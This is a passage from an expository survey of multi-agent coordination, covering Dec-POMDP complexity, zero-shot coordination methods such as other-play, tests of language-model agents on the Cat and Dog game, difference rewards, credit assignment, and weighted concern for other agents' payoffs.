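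A problem can have a huge number of candidate solutions and still be easy to solve. Twenty names can be ordered in more than two billion billion ways, yet a computer alphabetises them instantly. Bernstein and colleagues therefore had to show that no shortcut exists for finding joint policies, which they did by placing the problem in a complexity class. A problem is in P if some method solves it in time that grows at most polynomially with the length of its description, for example as the square or the cube. It is in PSPACE if a polynomial amount of memory is enough, however long the computation takes. NEXP is larger, and contains problems for which even checking a proposed solution may take exponential time. A problem is complete for a class if it is in the class and is as hard as any other problem in it.

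| Who chooses the actions | Finding the best policy |
|---|---|
| One agent that sees the whole state | P-complete |
| One agent that sees part of the state | PSPACE-complete |
| Two or more agents that each see part of the state | NEXP-complete |

These classifications assume fewer steps than states. With no limit on steps, no algorithm can solve every case of even the one-agent problem when the agent sees only part of the state. P and NEXP provably differ, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve the two-agent problem. If NEXP is also larger than the class of problems solvable in exponential time, as most researchers believe, the worst cases take longer than exponential time.

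The second agent makes such a difference because a lone agent can summarise its history as a belief, which assigns a probability to each state, whereas two agents with different histories hold different beliefs. Whether the first robot should push depends on whether the second will push, which depends on what the second has seen. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) attributes the jump from PSPACE to NEXP to the absence of a common belief state. A channel that makes every observation public removes the jump, because the agents can then all work out the same belief and act as a single agent. Gray's generals would need the same kind of channel to attack together.

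Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2000), in an earlier paper with the same title, gave a simpler proof that shows where the difficulty comes from. It starts from a puzzle already known to be NEXP-complete. Given some types of tile, rules about which types may lie side by side, and the size of a square board, the task is to decide whether tiles can cover the board without breaking a rule. In the coordination version, the environment picks two squares at random and reveals the position of one to each agent. Each agent then names a tile for its square. The pair loses a point if the answers clash, for instance if the agents name different tiles for the same square, or forbidden neighbours for adjacent squares. Neither agent knows the other's square, so they can be sure of never losing a point only if both answer from the same correct tiling of the entire board. A method for finding the best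 joint policy would therefore also solve the puzzle.

The board can be enormous even when its description is short. About twenty binary digits can specify a board with a million squares on each side, or a trillion in total. A single agent that knew both positions would have a far easier task, because it would need only two tiles that didn't clash.

Useful social laws are also hard to find. Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that finding one automatically is NP-complete in general, so a proposed law can be checked quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. They also identified conditions under which the search takes only polynomial time. The task is less demanding than solving a Dec-POMDP, because a law must let the agents reach their goals but need not produce the highest possible payoff.

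### What worst-case results leave open

A worst-case result shows that no method is fast on every problem of a given kind, but a designer usually has one particular problem to solve, which may be much easier than the worst case. Shoham and Tennenholtz adapted their laws for the robot grid from familiar rules of the road, without a general search. Settling for a nearly optimal policy may not help, however, because Rabinovich and colleagues showed in 2003 that approximating the best joint policy can be as hard as finding it.

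The problem is easier if the agents have little effect on one another. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) considers agents whose movements and observations are independent, and who together observe the whole state. Two rovers at separate sites might fit this description if their only connection is that their findings are worth more together. For such agents, the problem is NP-complete instead of NEXP-complete. Giving the agents a definite goal to reach, with no other simplification, does not make the problem easier.

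Interchangeable agents also make the problem easier, because the designer only has to choose how many agents follow each policy. Karabulut and Braun consider twelve such agents, each with two actions and two observations. Over two steps each agent has eight policies, so there are 8¹², or about 69 billion, ways to assign a policy to each named agent, but only 50,388 ways to choose how many agents follow each policy. Karabulut and Braun's method takes time that grows polynomially with the number of agents, provided that the agents fall into a small, fixed number of interchangeable groups. But the number of policies for each agent still grows very quickly with the number of steps.

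*Scalable Solution Methods for Dec-POMDPs with Deterministic Dynamics* (2025) presents a solver for large problems in which only the starting state is uncertain, such as some route planning for several robots. The solver breaks the joint problem into a series of single-agent problems. It is unsuitable if actions or sensors can have random results.

A problem's size can also be a poor guide to its difficulty. *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (2026) gives each agent a small fixed memory, which allows a search in polynomial time, though the best policy with a small memory may be worse than the best policy overall. In two large standard problems, one about pushing boxes and one about Mars rovers, agents could do without memory and react only to what they saw. Memory was essential in a much smaller problem, Dec-Tiger, in which two agents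 listen for a tiger behind one of two doors. Over 100 steps, agents without memory scored −123, agents with two memory states scored 120, and agents with four scored 152.

Agents that meet repeatedly may not need anyone to compute a joint policy. Wang, Akyol and Vasconcelos (2026), in *Learning to Coordinate over Networks with Bounded Rationality*, model a network of agents that repeatedly decide whether to join a collective task, which is worthwhile only if enough of their neighbours join too. At each step, one agent responds to its neighbours' last choices, with some chance of error. The more links the network has, the more likely all the agents are to be making the same choice in the long run. This process depends on repeated interaction, so agents that meet only once cannot rely on it.

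### Agents that have never met

A program that solves a Dec-POMDP gives each agent its part of a single joint policy. If two companies solve the same problem separately, their agents may hold parts of different joint policies, and each part may be useless without its counterpart.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difficulty with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Engineers commonly train agents by self-play, in which an agent practises with copies of itself. The agent soon settles on one of the nine better levers and scores 1 every time, but one training run may settle on the fourth lever and another on the seventh. The problem appears only in cross-play, when agents from separate runs play together. Strangers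 who pick at random among the nine levers match one time in nine and average 0.11, whereas they would score 0.9 if both picked the tenth.

Zero-shot coordination is the problem of coordinating with a partner at the first meeting, without practice or prior communication. The agents' designers may agree beforehand on a general method for producing agents, but not on what the agents should do in a particular game.

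Other-play is a method of this kind. Self-play maximises J(π₁, π₂), the expected payoff when the agents follow policies π₁ and π₂. Other-play maximises the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all relabellings φ that leave the game unchanged. In the lever game, φ shuffles the nine equal levers, so an agent that always pulls the fourth matches its partner only one time in nine. No relabelling moves the 0.9 lever, because no other lever pays the same. Other-play therefore chooses the 0.9 lever, which self-play would never do. In the matching game, High and Low pay different amounts, so no relabelling swaps them and other-play chooses High.

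Hu and colleagues argue that if every designer uses other-play, none can do better by switching to another method. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) calls their proof informal and restates the problem more precisely as finding the best algorithm to recommend to players who share no labels. One gap in the argument is that if two incompatible policies tie for best under other-play, separate designers can still end up with different ones.

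Hu and colleagues also tried other-play on Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a top score of 25. Players see one another's cards but not their own, and give a limited number of hints about colour or rank. Twelve agents trained by a leading self-play method averaged 24 with their training partners but 2.5 with one another. One agent used a hint about a certain colour to tell its partner to discard a card, while an agent from another run took the same hint as an instruction to play a different card.

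Other-play shuffled the colours during training, which raised the average cross-play score to 15. Training agents to also predict whether a card was playable did slightly better by itself, and the two methods together reached 22. Twenty members of a board-game club then averaged 15.75 points with an agent trained both ways and 9.15 with a self-play agent. But shuffling the colours does not remove private codes that work the same way for every colour. One agent, for example, used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card".

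Other-play also needs the designer to supply the relabellings. In *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) point out that finding them is computationally hard, and propose k-level reasoning, which doesn't need them. A level-1 agent learns the best reply to a partner that acts at random, a level-2 agent learns the best reply to the level-1 agent, and so on. Hu and colleagues had already tried this method without success, but Cui and colleagues obtained competitive results by training all the levels together.

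A smaller game, Cat and Dog, isolates the problem of private codes. One agent, Alice, sees either a cat or a dog, with equal probability. A wall separates her from the other agent, Bob, who can name the animal or decline to guess. Alice can turn on a light on Bob's side, leave it off, remove the wall, or end the game. The two agents share all payoffs.

| What happens | Joint payoff |
|---|---|
| Alice ends the game at once | 1 |
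| Alice removes the wall and Bob names the animal he sees | −5 + 10 = 5 |
| Alice uses the light and Bob guesses correctly | 10 |
| Alice uses the light and Bob guesses wrongly | −10 |
| Alice uses the light and Bob declines to guess | 0.5 |

If they had agreed that "on" meant cat, or that it meant dog, they would get 10 every time, but nothing in the game favours either code. Suppose Alice uses the light, Bob acts on it, and q is the probability that he reads it as she intends. The expected payoff is 10q − 10(1 − q) = 20q − 10, so using the light beats removing the wall, which yields 5, only if q is above three quarters. For strangers with two equally good codes, q is one half, so the light's expected payoff is zero and they do best to remove the wall.

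Other-play reaches this answer because swapping "cat" and "dog" leaves the game unchanged. Off-belief learning, which Hengyuan Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021 along with the game, reaches it differently. An agent trained by this method interprets its partner's past actions as if the partner had chosen them at random. Bob can learn nothing about the animal from a light that Alice might have switched at random, so she has no reason to use it. In Hanabi, an agent trained this way takes a hint that a card is blue to mean only that the card is blue.

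### Language models as strangers

Language models can play a game from its description without being trained on it, so they might notice the problem for themselves. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra et al., 2026) tested this on Cat and Dog and a range of other small games. Some models played as text agents, which choose one action at a time, and others as code agents, which write a program in advance that can take either role. The prompts explained how cross-play worked and asked the models to do well at it.

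In one game of Cat and Dog, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and GPT-5.2 played Bob. Gemini wrote in its reasoning that there was "no inherent reason" to prefer either code, then chose light on for cat because an action usually corresponds to the first option. GPT-5.2 reasoned that a light is a warning and so means dog, and called this "the natural convention". Bob guessed wrong, and the pair lost 10 points.

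Other models didn't use a consistent code. When Hayler and colleagues asked each model for Alice's move 100 times, Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral and Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned on the light whichever animal they saw, so the signal carried no information. GPT-5.2 removed the wall about three-quarters of the time. The average payoff was −0.75 in games between two copies of Grok 4.1 Fast, and 53% of those games ended with a payoff of zero or less. The average was 4.5 in games between two copies of GPT-5.2.

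Most of the models could not rely on a code they found natural, even with a copy of themselves, though Gemini 3 Pro could. When the researchers told GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical copy, it became more confident that they shared a code, but they did not. It removed the wall only about 5% of the time and otherwise turned on the light regardless of the animal.

More capable models were not reliably better. Two fairly small models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, found the best policy for strangers, while the much larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking did not. The effect of additional reasoning was just as mixed. GPT-5 mini averaged 3.2 points at low reasoning effort and 0.9 at high effort, because longer reasoning more often led it to imagine a convention that its partner did not share. Grok 4.1 Fast's average also fell, but by no more than chance could explain. Three newer models moved in the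 other direction, by very different amounts:

| How often Alice removed the wall | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |

GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than the older GPT-5.2. By reasoning more, an agent can recognise that a code is arbitrary, but it can also talk itself into adopting one.

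The models' choices also depended on wording that did not affect the payoffs. When the researchers replaced "on" and "off" with a red and a blue light, the GPT models removed the wall more often, while Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think removed it less often. Code agents often relied on alphabetical or numerical order. Some put "cat" before "dog" and "on" before "off", so they paired cat with "on". Others treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1, so they paired cat with "off". Alphabetical order also depends on the language, since in German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat). On Cat and Dog, code agents averaged nearly 10 when the same program played both roles, but −0.5 in cross-play between different models.

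Wording can help agents coordinate when they all interpret it the same way. One small card game has two equally good codes worth 10 and a safe option worth 8. Code agents from different models averaged 9.5, because nearly all of them matched the letters A and C to the numbers 1 and 2 in order. Earlier methods that ignore labels have to take the safe 8. But in a variant where only the reverse pairing earns the full 10, some agents chose that pairing for its higher payoff while others kept to alphabetical order, and the average was 6.5.

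Another game adds a distraction to the matching game. One lever has the highest payoff, 1.01, but a different lever is marked with a big red arrow. Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the lever with the highest payoff, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose the one with the arrow in all six runs. A label can thus serve as a focal point for machines, but it can also disrupt coordination in a game that has an obvious best answer.

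### Shared written principles

Hayler and colleagues propose that developers give their agents a short written statement of how to coordinate, which they call a coordination-friendly definition. It mentions no particular game, so developers can agree on it without knowing where their agents will meet. Under their hand-written version, an agent should avoid any action that assumes an arbitrary convention. The agent should judge an action not coordination-friendly if a different, equivalent signalling code would have worked as well, or if the two players could have swapped the roles it has in mind.

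These few lines were enough to solve Cat and Dog for text agents. Four models from different companies played in every combination of roles, and every game ended with the safe 5 when their prompts included the principles. Without the principles, the averages for different pairings ranged from −1 to 7. The range did not change when the models were shown examples of good play in other games, which suggests that they needed the principle spelled out. Each pairing played only five times, but the principles also eliminated all failures in longer tests of Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.2. Across nine different games, they made failure less frequent in six for Grok and in five for GPT-5.2.

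Code agents benefited less. Their average score in cross-play between different models rose from −0.5 to 4.5 on Cat and Dog, and they became more consistent in the game with the red arrow. Elsewhere the gap between self-play and cross-play hardly narrowed, partly because the programs they wrote to follow the principles often overlooked unusual cases.

Hayler and colleagues also had a language model write and revise principles, keeping the versions that did best on two games. The resulting text is about a third as long as the hand-written one and tells agents to prefer actions that make sense under several plausible interpretations by the partner, and to avoid those that work only if the partner guesses one unstated reason. As a text agent, Grok 4.1 Fast did better with this version than with the hand-written one. Neither version raised text agents' scores in a reduced form of Hanabi.

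The main drawback of the principles is that they make agents too cautious. In a repeated version of Cat and Dog, two agents play ten rounds, so an initially arbitrary signal can acquire a shared meaning. Always choosing the safe option earns 50 points over the ten rounds. Without the principles, pairs of Grok 4.1 Fast agents averaged 96 points and pairs of GPT-5.2 agents averaged 83, even though some games went badly. With the principles, both kinds of pair scored exactly 50 because they never took the chance to form a convention. Off-belief learning would have the same fault, since it treats the partner's past actions as random and so discards any meaning they have acquired.

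Hayler and colleagues consider too much caution a lesser fault than relying on a convention that doesn't exist. This is sensible for robots that might collide, but in the repeated game, caution lowered these pairs' scores far more than the failures it prevented would have. But those pairs were copies of one model, which makes a convention easier to form. Among code agents from different models, the principles raised the average score in the repeated game from 25 to 36, though with a wide margin of error, and both figures are below the 50 available from playing safe.

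The rule against reversible roles causes a different problem. In the two-task game, it rejects both ways of dividing the tasks, since each is the reverse of the other. In another game, two agents have to cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it for too long, so one should wait while the other crosses. With the hand-written principles, pairs of Grok 4.1 Fast agents stopped breaking the bridge, but the share of failed games rose from 14% to 30% because each agent waited for the other to go first. A 2024 video shows two Waymo cars stuck in the same way at a narrow passage, each trying to let the other through, although both came from the same company.

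## Whether designed payoffs make self-interest enough

Agents playing Hanabi share a single payoff, so they only have to work out how to coordinate. Engineers also build agents that each maximise their own payoff. Stirling, alone and with colleagues, argues that maximising individual payoffs is the wrong basis for machines meant to cooperate. The best reply is that the designer sets the payoffs, and can set them so that each agent benefits the group by maximising its own.

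### The argument against individual rationality

Game theory fixes each agent's payoffs before the game begins. Stirling calls these payoffs categorical, because they measure how good an outcome is for one agent without regard to how good it is for anyone else. Individual rationality, which means maximising only one's own interests, requires categorical payoffs, and an agent with such payoffs has nothing else to maximise.

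Nothing in this account refers to the group. Stirling quotes the game theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, who observed in 1957 that game theory does not assume group rationality, and that group rationality does not seem to follow from individual rationality. Even in cooperative game theory, which studies coalitions, an agent joins a coalition only to get more for itself. Archibald and colleagues add that optimising is something individuals do. If every agent gets the most it can for itself, the group may do badly, and the best result for the group may be bad for some of its members. The dilemma game and the two-task game both illustrate this.

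Stirling objects to adding up the agents' payoffs, as a designer might do to account for the group's welfare, because a weighted sum is appropriate only when the agents' preferences do not depend on one another. Archibald and colleagues rule out any measure of group welfare that comes from outside the group, because it would violate the agents' autonomy. They hold that an agent with no interest in others could coordinate only by accident, so cooperative agents need preferences that can respond to those of other agents.

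Most of this is right if the payoffs describe what the agents already want, as they do for human couriers. But a delivery robot has no interests until an engineer gives it something to maximise, so "its own payoff" is whatever number the engineer chose.

### The difference reward

The simplest choice is to give every agent the whole group payoff. In the late 1990s, David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer developed another method at NASA that gives each agent only its own contribution. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, call this payoff the "wonderful life utility", after Frank Capra's film about a man who sees what his town would have been like without him. It is more commonly called the difference reward, where a reward is a payoff that a learning agent receives as feedback.

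Suppose agent i takes action aᵢ, the others take actions a₋ᵢ, and the group payoff is G(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ). The difference reward is

Dᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) = G(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − G(cᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

where cᵢ is a fixed default action, usually doing nothing. If agent i switches from aᵢ to bᵢ while the others carry on as before, its reward changes by

Dᵢ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − Dᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) = [G(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − G(cᵢ, a₋ᵢ)] − [G(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − G(cᵢ, a₋ᵢ)]
= G(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − G(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

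The subtracted term does not depend on what agent i does, so a change in the agent's action changes its difference reward and the group payoff by the same amount. *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* points out that a designer could instead subtract any other quantity that does not depend on the agent's own action.

Game theorists call a game with this property a potential game. Such a game has a single function, the potential, which changes by as much as an agent's payoff whenever that agent alone changes its action. With difference rewards, the potential is the group payoff. Brown, Borowski and Marden (2017), in *Are Multiagent Systems Resilient to Communication Failures?*, note that the best joint results are then always equilibria, since no agent can gain by changing its action unless the group payoff rises. Agents that take turns improving their own rewards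 will also reach some equilibrium. Every improvement raises the group payoff, so they can never return to an earlier combination of actions, and eventually they run out of improvements.

### Why the signal is clearer

All of this is equally true if each agent receives the whole group payoff, which is the same formula with nothing subtracted. The difference reward has an advantage when agents have to learn from experience. Suppose a hundred robots deliver about 300 parcels a day, and one of them finds a route that lets it deliver four parcels instead of three. If its reward is the total, the extra parcel is hard to detect among the daily variation in the other 99 robots' deliveries. Its difference reward rises from 3 to 4 whatever the others do, as long as they are not competing for the same parcels.

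Wolpert and colleagues tested this on a version of the economist Brian Arthur's bar problem. Each week, 168 agents chose one of seven nights to visit a bar. A night was worth most to the group with six visitors, and less if it was emptier or more crowded. The agents learned which nights to prefer from the rewards they had received. In a typical run, the rewards led to very different results by week 2,000:

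| What each agent received | Average group payoff |
|---|---|
| An equal share of its night's value | 3.25 |
| The whole group payoff | 6.01 |
| The difference reward | 13.05 |

With difference rewards, six agents went on each of six nights and the other 132 went on the seventh, which is the best the group could do. Agents that received the whole group payoff eventually did as well, but took more than thirty times as long, or five times as long when only one night counted. The difference reward also takes less information to compute, because the value of every other night cancels out and an agent has to know only how many came on its own night.

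Groups that used equal shares, which seem the natural choice, got worse over time, with the agents spread evenly over seven overcrowded nights. This supports Stirling's claim that private interests do not combine into a group interest, even when they sum to it exactly, as equal shares always do. The fault lies in the choice of payoffs, since the agents with difference rewards were just as self-interested.

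### The reference games with new payoffs

In the two-task game, agents that split the value of a shared task both choose A. With difference rewards, each agent instead receives the group payoff minus what that payoff would be if the agent did neither task. If the other agent is at A, the group payoff without this agent is 10. Choosing A leaves the total at 10, for a reward of 0, while choosing B raises it to 14, for a reward of 4. If the other agent is at B, choosing A earns a reward of 14 − 4 = 10 and choosing B earns 0.

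| Two-task game with difference rewards | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| **Task A** | 0, 0 | 10, 4 |
| **Task B** | 4, 10 | 0, 0 |

Both agents choosing A is no longer an equilibrium. The agents now have two equilibria in which they divide the tasks, and each gives the highest group payoff, 14.

The original game was already a potential game, but its potential was not the group payoff. Under split values the potential is 15 if both agents choose A, 14 if they divide the tasks, and 6 if both choose B. An agent that leaves A to the other loses 1, and the potential falls by 1. According to *Potential Games are Necessary to Ensure Pure Nash Equilibria* (2014), when designers divide the value of each resource among its users, only rules that produce potential games, in some cases weighted ones, guarantee an equilibrium in every case. A guaranteed equilibrium may still be a poor one, as it is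 here. The difference reward helps because it makes the group payoff the potential.

Self-interest under these payoffs does not settle which agent takes B. Two agents that start at A and always react in the same way will keep switching together between B and A. The agent at A also gets the larger reward, so each would rather have the other move. In a third equilibrium, each agent chooses A with probability 5/7, and the group's reward averages only about 11.1.

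Learning agents usually drift away from this third equilibrium. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) proves that in potential games nearly all equilibria with randomised choices are unstable under common kinds of learning. Small differences between the two agents would therefore tend to grow until one specialises in A and the other in B. But two exact copies that start with the same probabilities and always make the same adjustments have no differences that could grow.

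A social law, or rule fixed in advance, would help such copies, and difference rewards make it easier to enforce. An agent that the law sends to B would gain 1 by disobeying under split values, but under difference rewards it would lose 4 if the other agent obeys.

The dilemma game changes in a similar way. With defecting as the default, an agent whose partner cooperates gets 6 − 1 = 5 for cooperating and 0 for defecting. If its partner defects, it gets 1 − 2 = −1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting. Mutual cooperation is now an equilibrium, but so is mutual defection, so the agents face a matching problem instead of a dilemma. In the matching game, both agents choosing Low remains an equilibrium.

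If the agents play many times, the designer can add noise to their choices. Brown and colleagues describe a learning rule under which agents take turns and occasionally choose a worse action at random. As these errors become rarer, agents in a potential game eventually spend nearly all their time at outcomes with the highest potential, such as both-High. Piliouras and colleagues find that the worst equilibria in several textbook games are so unstable that learning agents would hardly ever settle there. This finding helps little in the matching game, because an agent that switches away from both-Low on its own sees its payoff fall from 1 to 0.

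### What the designer has to know and control

The method works only if someone can set every agent's payoffs. If two firms each own one of the robots, each firm may want its own robot to take A. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (2024) gives an example in which two owners act through agents they control perfectly, but the loss of welfare can still be arbitrarily large because the owners themselves face a Prisoner's Dilemma.

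The designer also has to know the group payoff, G. Archibald and colleagues would object that the designer is imposing it from outside. But they admit they interpret autonomy more broadly than many current applications may require, and their objection has little force against a firm that programs its own warehouse robots. Stirling's doubts about adding up payoffs don't apply either, because G can be any measure of the joint result, not just a sum. However, the proof guarantees only that agents will raise G, so they will also sacrifice anything important that the designer has left out of it.

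The default case can be hard to calculate, because it may require working out how all the other agents would have reacted to one agent's absence. Wolpert and colleagues avoid this by replacing the agent's actions, and whatever those actions affected, with a fixed value in the formula for G. This is easy for attendance at a bar, but it requires a formula for G and a record of what everyone did. *The End of Reward Engineering* (2026) objects that difference rewards scale poorly and depend on information that agents don't normally have.

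Losing even a little of this information can make outcomes much worse. Brown and colleagues consider an agent that can no longer see one other agent's actions and so must estimate its own payoffs. They prove that in some potential games this makes every equilibrium arbitrarily bad, whatever reasonable estimation method the agent uses. This can happen even if the hidden agent has almost no effect on the first agent's payoff.

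### Credit among learning agents

The credit assignment problem is to work out how much each agent contributed to a joint result. *MarsRL* (2025) gives an example from a team of language models. A solver produces a correct answer, a verifier wrongly reports errors in it, and a corrector still returns the right answer. Rewarding all three for the final answer reinforces the verifier's mistake. Research on such teams is at an early stage. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) surveys 69 papers on credit assignment for language models, and only six of them concern several agents.

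*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applies the difference reward to a pair of models in which a Thinker writes out some reasoning and a Solver uses it to answer. The Thinker's credit is the pair's score minus the score the Solver gets alone, so a Thinker that adds nothing gets no credit. Compared with a shared reward, this raised accuracy on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, by 1 to 2.2 percentage points for each of four models. Results on other problem sets were uneven, and on one of them a model gained 15 points while another lost 12.5. The Solver's credit can't be calculated in the same way, because without a Solver there is no answer to score.

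*The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) assigns credit to an agent's message by replacing the message rather than removing the agent. The method returns the team to the point where the agent wrote the message, inserts an alternative, and lets the other agents continue to the end. The message's credit is its average result minus the average for the alternatives. Removing an agent gives later agents an input they would not normally see, which shifts the credit of all the removed agent's possible messages by the same amount. This shift cancels when comparing one agent's messages with each other, as the subtracted term does in the proof, but it distorts comparisons between agents.

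Two-agent teams trained by this method scored 82.8% on MATH500, against 74.5% for teams trained by giving every message in a run the same credit. The method is less informative in longer chains. Chen and colleagues split the re-runs in half and compared how each half ranked the first agent's possible messages. The correlation between the rankings was 0.64 with two agents but only 0.01 with ten, mainly because the first of ten messages made hardly any difference to the answer. The re-runs also require more computation as the number of messages grows, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) notes. The credit is exact only if the record includes everything that affects the later agents, which may not be possible when they act on the outside world.

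Even agents with no conflict of interest can fail to learn what would help them all. *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Malenfant and Richards, 2025) describes a task in which two agents each have a door to open but share one key. Each gets a small reward for opening its own door, and both get a larger one if both doors open. An agent should therefore drop the key after using it, and it loses nothing by doing so, but the other agent can't tell that anyone left the key for it. Agents trained with any of the standard methods tested opened both doors less often than agents acting at random. One of those methods, COMA, credits each agent by comparing its action with the alternatives it had. When the agents could also see their own last action, those trained separately with a simple method began to succeed, while those trained with methods designed for groups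 still failed.

In some tasks, agents get no learning signal until several of them act together. If a beam takes two robots to lift, a robot that tries alone gets a difference reward of zero, the same as if it had stayed away. In *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration*, Aydeniz, Loftin and Tumer (2026) address this by also rewarding each agent for exploring in ways that fit what its teammates are observing. The extra reward sped up learning, particularly in tasks that needed close coordination.

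*Local Work, Global Progress* (Ilin and Richtárik, 2026) combines individual contributions with a central check. Three language-model agents each planned routes for three robots on a shared grid. Each agent scored new routes by its own delivery costs plus a correction for known collisions with the other agents' robots. When the correction is exact, this amounts to a difference reward with the current routes as the default. The team delivered every robot without a collision in all 40 runs with the correction, but in only 2 of 20 without it. On one map, 6 of the 10 uncorrected runs got stuck because each agent had found the best routes by its own measure, even though robots were still colliding.

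The corrected agents still needed a coordinator to decide which of their proposals to accept, because two changes that each improve the plan can clash when made together. When Ilin and Richtárik merged all the changes without checking them, the plan got worse in 32 of 185 rounds on one map and 37 of 148 on the other. A few of the checked plans also ended slightly short of the best possible result. Improving them would have required two agents to change routes at once, but neither could gain by changing alone, so the coordinator had no improvement to accept.

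## Giving weight to other agents' payoffs

A difference reward changes what an agent receives, and the agent then maximises its reward as selfishly as before. A designer can instead leave the payoffs alone and have each agent take account of the others' payoffs when it chooses. The simplest way to do this is weighted concern, in which an agent adds the others' payoffs, multiplied by a weight, to its own. If the first agent plays x and the second plays y, the first maximises

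V₁(x, y) = u₁(x, y) + α·u₂(x, y)

where α is the weight on the second agent's payoff. An agent with α = 0 is individually rational. An agent with α = 1 has equal concern, which means that it counts the other's payoff as fully as its own and so maximises the group payoff. Weights above 1 put the other agent first, and negative weights make an agent spiteful.

An engineer could describe V₁ as a new payoff for a selfish agent to maximise without changing the mathematics. *Socially Intelligent Reasoning for Autonomous Agents* (Hogg and Jennings, 2001) gives a practical reason to keep the agent's own interests separate from those of others. Combining them into a single number makes it hard to see how and why the agent balances them, whereas an explicit weight lets the designer or the agent adjust that balance.

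### From Harsanyi's theorem to responsible agents

The weighted sum comes from welfare economics. In 1955 John Harsanyi proved a theorem about a planner or moral observer who ranks outcomes for a whole society. As Mongin (1994) states it, the theorem has two assumptions. The individuals and the planner all have von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which means that each of them ranks risky prospects by their expected value. And whenever every individual is indifferent between two prospects, the planner is indifferent too. The planner's utility must then have the form

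W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b

where a₁ to aₙ are fixed weights and b is a constant that never affects a choice. If the planner must also prefer whatever all the individuals prefer, there is a version of the sum with no negative weights.

The two-task game shows why the assumptions lead to a sum. One division of the tasks gives the agents payoffs of 10 and 4, and the other gives them 4 and 10. Suppose a third outcome gave each agent 7. A coin toss between the two divisions also gives each agent an expected 7, so both agents are indifferent between the coin toss and the third outcome, and the planner must be too. The planner values the coin toss at the average of the two divisions' values, so this average must equal the value of the third outcome. Any weighted sum meets this condition. A planner who judged outcomes by the worst-off agent's payoff would violate it, because they would value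 each division at 4 and the third outcome at 7. The theorem therefore rules out a preference for equal payoffs as such, and Hogg and Jennings acknowledge that decisions based on such sums may be unfair to some agents.

Harsanyi's theorem describes how a planner should judge outcomes but does not determine how large the weights should be. Computer scientists wanted a rule that an agent could act on. In *Towards a social level characterisation of socially responsible agents* (1997), Jennings and Campos proposed the principle of social rationality, under which an agent in a responsible society may choose any action "whose joint benefit is greater than its joint loss". *On being responsible* (David, Sichman and Coelho, 1999) quotes the principle and explains that joint benefit combines the benefit to the individual with the benefit to the overall system.

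The word "may" makes this weaker than a rule of maximisation. The principle permits actions without requiring or ranking them. It also applies to one agent's action at a time. If both agents in the two-task game are at A, the principle permits each of them to move to B, because the other agent would gain more than the mover would lose. But if both move, the group payoff falls from 10 to 4.

Hogg and Jennings made the rule more precise by having each agent choose the available action that maximises Harsanyi's weighted sum. Such an agent ranks outcomes in two ways, by its own payoff and by what it believes is best for the society.

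David and colleagues object that agents act to achieve goals, and that measuring their performance by utility misses this. For example, a company may buy a newspaper purely for prestige, even if it expects to lose money. A defender of the weighted sum could reply that prestige can have a utility too. Their stronger objection is that maximising everyone's utility takes a great deal of computation. David and colleagues propose simpler rules, such as letting an agent adopt another's goal if it knows that one of its actions will achieve it. However, they assume for now that the agents' goals never conflict. In the dilemma game and the two-task game, an agent that helps gives up some of its own payoff, and it can't tell from a list of goals how much is worth giving up.

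### The reference games with weighted concern

In the dilemma game, an agent with weight α values the four outcomes as follows. The rows are its own actions and the columns are the other agent's.

| Dilemma game with concern α | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 + 3α | −3 + 4α |
| **Defect** | 4 − 3α | 1 + α |

If the other agent cooperates, cooperating is better when 3 + 3α > 4 − 3α, or α > 1/6. If the other agent defects, cooperating is better only when −3 + 4α > 1 + α, or α > 4/3. Between 1/6 and 4/3, an agent does best to match the other's choice, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. Equal concern (α = 1) falls inside this range, so two agents that care only about maximizing the group payoff can still both defect, as they can with difference rewards.

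A larger weight makes this matching problem easier. If an agent thinks the other will cooperate with probability p, cooperating has the higher expected value when p is above (4 − 3α)/(3 + 3α).

| Weight α | Confidence needed to cooperate |
|---|---|
| 1/4 | 87% |
| 1/2 | 56% |
| 3/4 | 33% |
| 1 | 17% |

An agent that gives the other's payoff a weight of 1/4 needs to be nearly certain that the other will cooperate before it should do so itself. An agent that weighs both payoffs equally should cooperate even if it has no idea what the other will do and so puts the chance of cooperation at one half. Agents that care more about each other's payoffs can therefore cooperate with less confidence that the other will too.

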